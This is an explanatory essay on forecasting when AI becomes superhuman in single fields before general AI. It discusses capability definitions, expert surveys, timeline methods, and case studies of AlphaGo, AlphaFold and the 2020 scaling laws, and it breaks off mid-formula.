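# Forecasting superhuman AI in single fields before general AI

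## What "superhuman but not general" means and how its arrival is forecast

An AI system is superhuman in a field when it outperforms the best human specialists at that field's tasks under a stated test. Chess programs have been superhuman for about two decades, but they can only play chess. General AI (often AGI, for artificial general intelligence) would match or exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many systems fall between the two, beating everyone at one task and losing to ordinary people at another. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to predict when machines would reach particular human skills, and their dates have often been many years too early or too late.

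Engineers can reach superhuman skill with a specialised system, which they build and train for one task or a small family of tasks. Two examples from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) are AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Engineers can also train a general model on broad data, much of it text, and let people use it for whatever they like, as with the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. "General" here describes the model's training and uses, but the model may still be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, a profile that researchers call jagged ability.

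In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, which they define as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from its first day. This nearly follows from the definition, because a system's claim to generality depends on its weaker skills, and unless all its skills improve in step, the stronger ones will be far past the human level when the weaker ones reach it. Some superhuman skills should therefore appear before general AI, but how long before and in which fields is much harder to predict.

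### Better than whom?

"Better than humans" can mean better than most people, better than the best person, or better than a whole profession working together. People often switch between these meanings, and forecasts based on them can differ by decades.

"Better than most people" is the easiest standard to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The tasks cover ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, the researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

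Burnell and colleagues mention a stronger test, in which the system must also beat the top scorer, but note that it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum. The median of a thousand people would hardly change if you drew another thousand, but the maximum depends on one person. A representative sample will also almost never contain the world's best Go player or the best number theorist. To show that a system beats the best person, someone has to find that person and arrange a contest. Games and competitions with ratings already provide a way to do both. In most other fields, someone must first decide which ability to compare and who is best at it.

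Outperforming a whole profession is a far higher bar, which Genewein and colleagues use to define artificial superintelligence (ASI). They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 cut-off prevents the experts from first building a superintelligence and then having it solve the problem.

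The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Because the definition requires this breadth, he ruled out the chess program Deep Fritz, which is clever only at chess. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo and AlphaFold for the same reason. The definition doesn't specify whether "humans" means the best individual or everyone together.

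How much this matters depends on the field. In chess, a committee of grandmasters probably plays little better than the world champion does alone, so a program that beats the champion has beaten more or less everybody. In mathematics, however, outscoring most students in a contest is far from outscoring every contestant, which is itself far from solving a problem the whole profession has failed to solve for decades. Even solving such a problem would not show how well the system would do on the thousands of others that mathematicians work on, or at choosing which of them deserve the effort.

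### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced the "Levels of AGI" in *Position*. The levels form a grid with six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper lists the performance thresholds used here. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are from the original 2023 version.

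| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | online crowd work done by people |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
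| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none |

The modern chess engine Stockfish belongs in the bottom row of the narrow column because no human can beat it. AlphaFold is there too, because it does its one task better than the world's top scientists could by looking at the sequence. AlphaGo is one row up, among the virtuosos. But Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman in its domain, and two of them, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also worked on the 2023 grid. Evidently, even the same researchers don't always draw the line between "better than 99%" and "better than all" in the same place.

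A chatbot is harder to place on the grid. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, restates the grid and notes that, by its definitions, systems from about 2024 were still at that level. Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with the next level, Competent, and say that current models are not general enough to reach it. Yet they list among AI's achievements a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added external force. A model that had produced such a proof would rank near the highest narrow level if judged on research mathematics alone, but would stay near the lowest general level if judged on everything. This is because a system must perform at a given level across most tasks to earn that general level.

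The grid therefore hides how uneven a jagged system's abilities are, and several researchers have proposed repairs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a yes-or-no property, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two columns with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) has a simpler fix, an extra "broad" column for systems that handle diverse tasks across several domains. Burnell and colleagues replace the single label with a profile that scores each of their ten faculties separately. The profile seems the most accurate description of a system that is excellent at some tasks and very poor at others, although it doesn't help anyone who wants a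 single arrival date.

### Timelines and where they come from

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a defined ability will first exist. Its median is the date by which the forecaster gives the ability a 50% chance of existing. The median is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two people may both give a median of 2045 when one is nearly sure the ability will arrive in the 2040s and the other thinks 2028 and 2100 are both quite possible.

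Every timeline also needs a resolution criterion, the written test that decides whether the event has happened. A good example uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, counted by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a given success rate. In the 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants forecast when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. Because all the groups forecast the same event, their median dates can be compared directly: 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of AI) and 2037 for the public.

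The same institute also shows how easily this goes wrong. It asked LEAP, its standing panel of experts on AI, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this figure as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism. The forecast share is not that probability, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23% even if they think the scenario itself has no chance of happening.

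Forecasts of AI come mainly from expert surveys, superforecasters, prediction platforms, extrapolated trends and formal models, and each has a typical weakness.

Surveys of AI researchers draw on people who know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting. Superforecasters have the opposite profile. Neither group is always the more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI progress will speed up enough to fit advances on the scale of those from 2018 to 2024 into two years. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. On the eight-hour software tasks, however, superforecasters expected the earlier date.

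Prediction platforms collect probability estimates from the public, and some are markets where people bet money. Each question has to be settled, so users tend to write questions that are easy to settle, such as whether an AI will reach a certain score on a named test. An AI can then reach the score well before it has the ability the test was meant to measure.

Trend extrapolation takes a measured quantity and projects it forward. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend holds, success rates on most text-based tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030. Success here means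 minimally sufficient quality, a standard far below the work of the best specialist, so the trend does not show when models will outperform every human.

Models of AI progress start from its inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They consider this the tractable half of the problem. Predicting what abilities that compute will produce is much harder, and the growth rate itself will change if AI speeds up AI research.

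These methods give different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and compute-based models, and 2047 from the most recent large-scale expert survey as of early 2026. Part of the gap must come from definitions, since a market question about AGI and a survey question about "every task" describe different events.

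### The first field and the last

"When will AI beat us?" can refer to the first field in which AI surpasses humans, a typical field, or the last. Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the three answers can be.

Take ten fields, each waiting for its superhuman system. Let each waiting time follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, so that a field has the same chance of falling in any year (about 5%) however long it has already waited. Suppose first that the fields are independent. Ten fields, each falling at a rate of one per 20 years, produce between them one fall every 2 years, so the first goes after 2 years on average. Nine are left, and the next wait averages 20/9, or 2.2 years. Then it is 20/8, and so on, until a single field remains and takes another 20 years by itself. The average wait for the last field is the sum of all these:

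20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 58.6 years.

If the waiting times are instead perfectly correlated, because a single discovery makes AI superhuman in every field, all ten fields are reached on the same day, after 20 years on average. The gap between first and last shrinks from almost 57 years to zero, even though the forecast for each field is unchanged.

In one intermediate case, AI becomes superhuman in a field through either a breakthrough specific to that field or a shared breakthrough that covers every remaining field. If the mean wait is 40 years for each field's own breakthrough and 40 years for the shared one, the mean wait for any one field is still 20 years.

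| Assumption | Any one field | First of ten | Last of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 years | 2 years | 58.6 years |
| Half of the risk shared | 20 years | 3.6 years | 36.4 years |
| Perfectly correlated | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |

The result also depends on how narrowly you define a field. With a hundred independent fields instead of ten, AI becomes superhuman in the first after about ten weeks on average and in the last after 104 years.

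This illustration is simplified. Real fields differ in difficulty, the chance of success changes from year to year, and there is no agreed list of fields. But it isolates the quantity in dispute, the correlation between fields. Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved across many text-based tasks together, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. This suggests a fairly strong correlation, at least among tasks chosen because a language model could attempt them. It is much weaker evidence on whether progress in writing reports goes with progress in driving.

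The arithmetic is also a reason to judge forecasters a little less harshly. Suppose a forecast for all ten independent fields is exactly right, with a mean of 20 years for each. There is still a 63% chance that at least one field will fall within the first two years. Anyone who later singles out that field will see what looks like a terrible forecast. Showing that forecasters' predicted dates were really too late requires their record on all the fields they were asked about, including those where AI came late.

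### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted expert forecasts come from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. For the last two, the group invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues, up from two venues before. AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* gives 2,778 respondents for 2023 from about 20,000 invitations, a response rate of 15%. For the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports 2,052 responses from 19,874 invitations, or 10%. The group analysed 1,580 of those responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

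AI Impacts defends these response rates by citing a review of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%. Based on that review, surveys as large as its own would be expected to get about 10%. It also cites a similar survey of AI researchers that got 4%. A greater concern is that people who respond may differ from those who don't. To limit this, the group pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague ("the future of AI progress"), so that people with strong views on AI risk have no special reason to join or refuse. Some bias remains, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia answered less often than others and expect advanced AI sooner. A balanced sample would probably give a somewhat earlier date. According to Portfolio, the group also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues where the group finds people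 to survey.

The central question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains how the 2023 survey turned answers into a date. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, to each respondent's three points. They then averaged the curves year by year. The median date that newspapers report is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%.

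Respondents got the question in one of two forms. Half named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

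In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the processing matters. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a date 150 years out, and the fitted curve turned it into 99.98%. Such errors mostly cancel out when the responses are averaged, but wide disagreement remains, with the middle 70% of respondents placing a 50% chance of HLMI anywhere from 7 to 50 years out. Adamczewski would prefer not to publish a single median date, and suggests giving the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance instead.

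The largest discrepancy comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts asks other respondents, chosen at random, when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. In the December 2024 round, the median date was 2042 for all tasks (it had been 2061 in 2016) and 2098 for all occupations, 56 years later. Because respondents were assigned at random, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

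Grace and colleagues, who found a gap of about 70 years in 2023, do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The word "occupation" may make respondents think of physical work, or of when employers will adopt the machines, although the question asks only about feasibility. Before the occupation question, respondents also forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers will be automated, and name a job that they expect to be among the last automated.

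That warm-up may have affected the answers a good deal. Both questions are formally about the last field in which AI surpasses people, but only one group had just been prompted to picture that field. Someone who reads "every task" may well imagine a typical task and answer for that, and in the ten-field example with independent fields, the typical wait and the last are almost 39 years apart. This is a guess that the surveys were not designed to test. If it is right, 2042 is partly a forecast for ordinary fields and 2098 is closer to a forecast for the hardest one. Adamczewski merged the two questions for the 2023 round and got a median of 2073, between that year's 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations in the same comparison. He also found that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, so the public's idea of what AI researchers expect comes mostly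 from the earlier date.

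## Go and protein structure: specialised systems that arrived early

People who think forecasters underestimate AI usually cite two specialised systems from DeepMind first. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about eight years before some well-informed people had expected a program to do so. In November 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, which surprised biologists even more. AlphaFold is good evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, but whether AlphaGo is depends a good deal on whose forecast you pick.

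### What people expected of computer Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Chess programs search through sequences of legal moves, then score the resulting positions. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained in *Go-bot, Go* why this method fails in Go. A chess player has roughly 40 legal moves, while a Go player can have more than 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Scoring is harder still, because a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, and that may stay unclear for most of the game.

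From about 2005, programmers avoided the scoring problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If its side wins 73% of the random games that begin with move A and 54% of those that begin with move B, A is probably the better move. The program stores these results in a growing tree and plays more of its random games from the promising branches. It then chooses the move with the most wins, because a 65% win rate over 100,000 games is more reliable than 70% over ten.

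Programs improved quickly with this method, then more slowly. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones. Schaeffer and colleagues took this result to be the level of a very strong amateur. They expected programs to match the grandmasters "eventually" and gave no date.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought it would take about another decade for a program to beat the top human players. Brundage discusses this remark in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that programs were gaining about one amateur grade a year and that, at this rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

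Some forecasts were much closer. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength, which put superhuman play four years away. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Around the same time, most people at a gathering of game-AI experts agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Nobody had surveyed the field properly, so the supposed expert consensus that it would take ten years rests on a few remarks that journalists repeated.

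### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) presented the system in *AlphaGo*.

Adrian (2015), a user of the forecasting platform Metaculus, posted a question about Go, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. The forecast stood at 90% when the question closed on 1 March, but it is less impressive because Fan Hui's defeat had been public for a month by then.

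The next opponent, Lee Sedol, was far stronger. He had won 18 international titles and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Forecasters on Metaculus and another platform, Good Judgment Open, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Brundage used DeepMind's figures on how AlphaGo's rating rose with more hardware to estimate its strength with the match's longer thinking time. He put it at roughly Lee's level without counting any improvements since October, so he thought it had a very good chance. AlphaGo won 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

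### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, which are large formulas that engineers fit to examples. Its policy network gives each legal move in a board position a probability, and its value network estimates who will win from that position.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. For the value network, the team generated 30 million new self-play games and took a single position from each. Neighbouring positions in one game are nearly identical and share a result, so a network trained on whole games tends to memorise those games.

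During a match, AlphaGo's search repeatedly followed the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One was the average result of exploring that move so far, and the other was a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P was the policy network's probability for the move and N was the number of times the search had already tried it. Suppose the policy network gave one move a probability of 40% and the search had tried it 99 times. Its bonus would be proportional to 0.40/100, or 0.004. For an untried move with a probability of only 2%, the figure would be 0.02, five times as large. The search therefore began with plausible moves but still explored strange ones. AlphaGo evaluated the end of a branch by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. When the search finished, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often.

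AlphaGo's policy network narrows the search tree, and its value network makes it shallower. Brundage points out that even without tree search, AlphaGo outperformed the existing programs that used it.

### AlphaGo Zero and self-play

In early 2016, it was still unclear how much AlphaGo's strength depended on learning from human games. DeepMind answered this question in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which used none. It started with the rules of Go and a randomly initialised network. A single network produced both the move probabilities and an estimate of who would win.

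For each move of each practice game, the program ran a search of 1,600 steps guided by its current network. The search gave a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it had visited each move. When the game ended there was also a result, z, equal to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that discourages extreme settings. The first part pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's first impression p towards the verdict of the search. Because a search usually plays better than the bare network that guides it, the network is always copying a slightly stronger player than itself. The improved network then guides a better search, and the loop repeats.

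After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol. It used 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the older version used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs passed the level of human beginners. The May 2017 version of AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, but three games are too few to prove that it was better than he was. The October version then won 89% of its games against the May version, which means odds of about 8 to 1. In the usual rating systems odds multiply, so if the May version had only an 11% chance of winning each game against Ke, the October version would have been his equal. The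 May version's three wins suggest that its chance was higher than that, which would make the October version stronger than Ke.

### Winning on a human's number of practice games

Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games of Go in his life. At its average pace, AlphaGo Zero played that many in about the first 45 minutes of training, when it was still worse than a human beginner.

In May and June 2016, a few weeks after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, AI Impacts asked respondents to its first survey of AI researchers when AI would beat the best Go players after training only on as many games as those players have played. The question gave 50,000 games as Lee's total and an estimated hundred million as AlphaGo's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a median answer of 17.6 years from 42 respondents, or around the start of 2034.

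Without the condition on practice games, the correct answer would have been March 2016. The condition moved the date by almost 18 years because it made the question about how efficiently a machine learns, rather than whether it can win. When AI Impacts asked again in 2023, Go with a human's number of practice games was not among the six tasks that Grace and colleagues list as more than ten years away. That puts the median at 2033 or earlier, so the expected date may have barely moved in seven years.

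The same survey suggests that experts sometimes overestimate how quickly AI will improve at games. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that the experts had expected about 9 of the survey's 32 narrow milestones to be met by early 2022, and that 10 had been. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted, while game playing had advanced more slowly.

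### Was Go really early?

Brundage argued that AlphaGo looked more sudden than it was, mainly because DeepMind had spent so much more than anyone before it. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs). He could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and only one, from Facebook, that definitely used GPUs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. Rival programs were also improving fast by late 2015, as their programmers added neural networks too. On the weakest hardware DeepMind tested, AlphaGo was only slightly ahead of the older programs.

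Researchers already knew that more computing power improved Go programs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that running a Go program six times faster adds about 260 Elo points in the middle of the rating range, and less at higher ratings. (A 400-point lead means odds of winning of about 10 to 1.) By that rule, going from one GPU to 280 should add about 800 points. In DeepMind's tests it added nearly 1,000, enough to take the program from amateur to professional strength.

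Most of AlphaGo's gain from extra hardware came from adding a second GPU, which raised its rating from about 2,180 to about 2,740. That put it some 800 points above the rival program Crazy Stone, which implies odds of about 100 to 1 in AlphaGo's favour. Another 278 GPUs, and many more ordinary processors, added only about 430 points. A university group could have afforded two GPUs in 2015. Hardware probably explains why AlphaGo was ready for Lee Sedol in March 2016 and not a year or two later, but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo was so far ahead of other programs.

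The point about effort is stronger. Coulom and Bostrom extrapolated from what tiny teams had achieved, and progress sped up when a rich company joined in. This explains their mistake, but it was still a mistake, because anyone who forecasts a date is also forecasting how hard people will try.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a way to measure how far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend. It converts a jump into the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, and classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. The group found moderate or large jumps in 20 of 38 technological trends, which it had chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. It found no jump of over ten years in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet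 won the field's main contest by a wide margin.

AI Impacts has not completed a case study of Go, and its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves open whether AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was a discontinuity. A rough estimate of AlphaGo's jump depends on which earlier trend is used. At Bostrom's rate of one grade a year, AlphaGo made about ten years of progress in two, a jump of eight years, which is just short of a moderate discontinuity. On Yamashita's trend, there was no jump.

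Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws the opposite lesson in a passage that Issa Rice's wiki quotes in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He grants that nearly all of AlphaGo's ingredients already existed, but he finds this more worrying, because a small amount of new technology still broke the trend in playing strength. If he is right, steady progress in research gives little assurance that ability won't jump suddenly. However, his argument depends on the trend having broken, and Yamashita's forecast casts some doubt on that.

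Measured against the win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, the forecasts come out as follows.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | about 2024, if the trend continued | about 8 years too late |
| Bowling | early 2015 | 2020 at the latest | none, since the limit held |

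If AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 counts as the arrival of superhuman Go, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early and the two ten-year forecasts were about seven years too late.

### Protein structure and the CASP test

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids costs little, but measuring the shape in the laboratory, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Biologists had therefore wanted for about 50 years to calculate the shape from the sequence.

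Since 1994, researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured or will soon measure, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measurements. Because the shapes are unpublished, teams can't look up the answers or tune their programs to them. Few fields outside games have such a clean test, which matters for explaining in general why some specialised systems arrived early.

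The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible, work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. If 60% are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is about 84. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, regards a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

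From 2006 to 2016, teams in the contest made little progress on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative whose shape they could copy. The best team's median score on these proteins stayed between roughly 30 and 40.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018 and placed first. Its system, AlphaFold, gave the best prediction for 25 of 43 hard targets, while the runner-up managed 3. AlphaFold's median score on such proteins was a little under 60 out of 100.

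The first AlphaFold improved on a method other groups were already using, which compares slightly different versions of the same protein from related species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change at one has to be offset at the other. AlphaFold's network turned these patterns into a probability distribution for the distance between every pair of amino acids. A separate program then bent a model of the chain until it fitted those distances.

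In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all proteins and 87 on the hardest ones, 25 points above the next best predictions. It outperformed around 100 other teams, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020). MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) put its typical error at about the width of an atom. CASP's organisers called it a solution to the problem and judged it about as accurate as laboratory work for about two-thirds of the proteins.

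Some organisers set an extra test because they were worried about cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, supplied a membrane protein from an ancient group of microbes. His laboratory had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for ten years to work out its structure. Using AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, the laboratory solved it in half an hour.

DeepMind had rebuilt the system almost completely. AlphaFold 2 uses two tables, one lining up the related sequences and one describing every pair of amino acids, and passes information back and forth between them many times. Part of this process pushes the pairs towards distances that are possible in real space. For example, if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. The network then outputs the positions of the atoms directly, without a separate bending program, and feeds its answer back in for a few more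 rounds of correction. Because all of these steps form one network, training can use errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier step.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive over half a century. It also had AlphaFold predict shapes for some 350,000 other sequences and added the confident predictions to the training set. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) puts the computing at a modest level, equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. Other organisations could have paid for that, so the objection about hardware is much weaker here than for Go. The team's size and skill surely mattered, but a better design accounts for most of the jump between 2018 and 2020.

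### What biologists had expected

No one seems to have asked biologists in advance when AI would predict protein structures accurately. The 2016 survey of AI researchers covered Go, laundry and pop songs, but not proteins. Most of the evidence for surprise therefore comes from remarks made after the result. Moult told reporters that the field had been stuck on the problem for nearly 50 years, as Muoio reports in *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy* (2020). DeepMind quotes the structural biologist and Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan as saying that the result came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". A company is unlikely to quote a biologist who expected its result, so these remarks should carry somewhat less weight.

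CASP's own scores are a better guide. A forecaster in 2016 who started from a score of about 40 on the hardest proteins and assumed a generous gain of one point a year would have predicted a score of 87 in the 2060s. Two years later, after the first AlphaFold scored nearly 60, the same method would have given a gain of about nine points a year and a score of 87 by the 2022 contest. So "decades early" fairly describes the result as seen from 2016, but the result should have been much less surprising to anyone who had followed the 2018 contest closely.

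### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape. It doesn't show how the chain folds into that shape, and it normally gives a single structure even for proteins that work by switching between several. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. When DeepMind applied the system to nearly every human protein in 2021, it made confident predictions for 58% of the amino-acid positions. AlphaFold 2 does badly when a protein has few known relatives, and it doesn't reliably predict how a single mutation changes a structure.

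A protein's shape may suggest which molecules it can bind, but not what it does in a living cell or whether blocking it would cure a disease. Drug developers still have to find a molecule that works and is safe in people, which takes most of their time and money. A project that began with an AlphaFold structure in 2021 would normally still be in trials in 2026, if it had got that far.

In July 2022, DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those catalogued. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3, also from 2024, extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In 2026, biologists usually look up the shape of an ordinary single protein. The harder problems are large complexes, RNA, moving proteins and how strongly a drug binds.

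The arrival date for the CASP task is November 2020. Extrapolating the trend up to 2016 gave a date in the 2060s, about 40 years too late, while extrapolating the trend as it stood after the 2018 contest gave 2022, two years too late.

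## GPT-3 and the forecasts revised in 2020

In 2020, before AlphaFold 2 won its contest that November, several forecasters moved up their dates for general AI in response to language models. In January, researchers at OpenAI published formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more computing power. In May, the company announced GPT-3, a general model that could attempt dozens of tasks it hadn't been trained for. GPT-3 wasn't superhuman in any field, but it impressed people because it was so much better than its predecessor, GPT-2, even though OpenAI had changed little apart from the scale.

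### The scaling laws of January 2020

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it a 20% chance has a loss of 1.6.

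Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. The loss fell along a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the training compute, so long as the other two weren't holding the model back. For compute C, spent on a model of the best size for the budget, the law is

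L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

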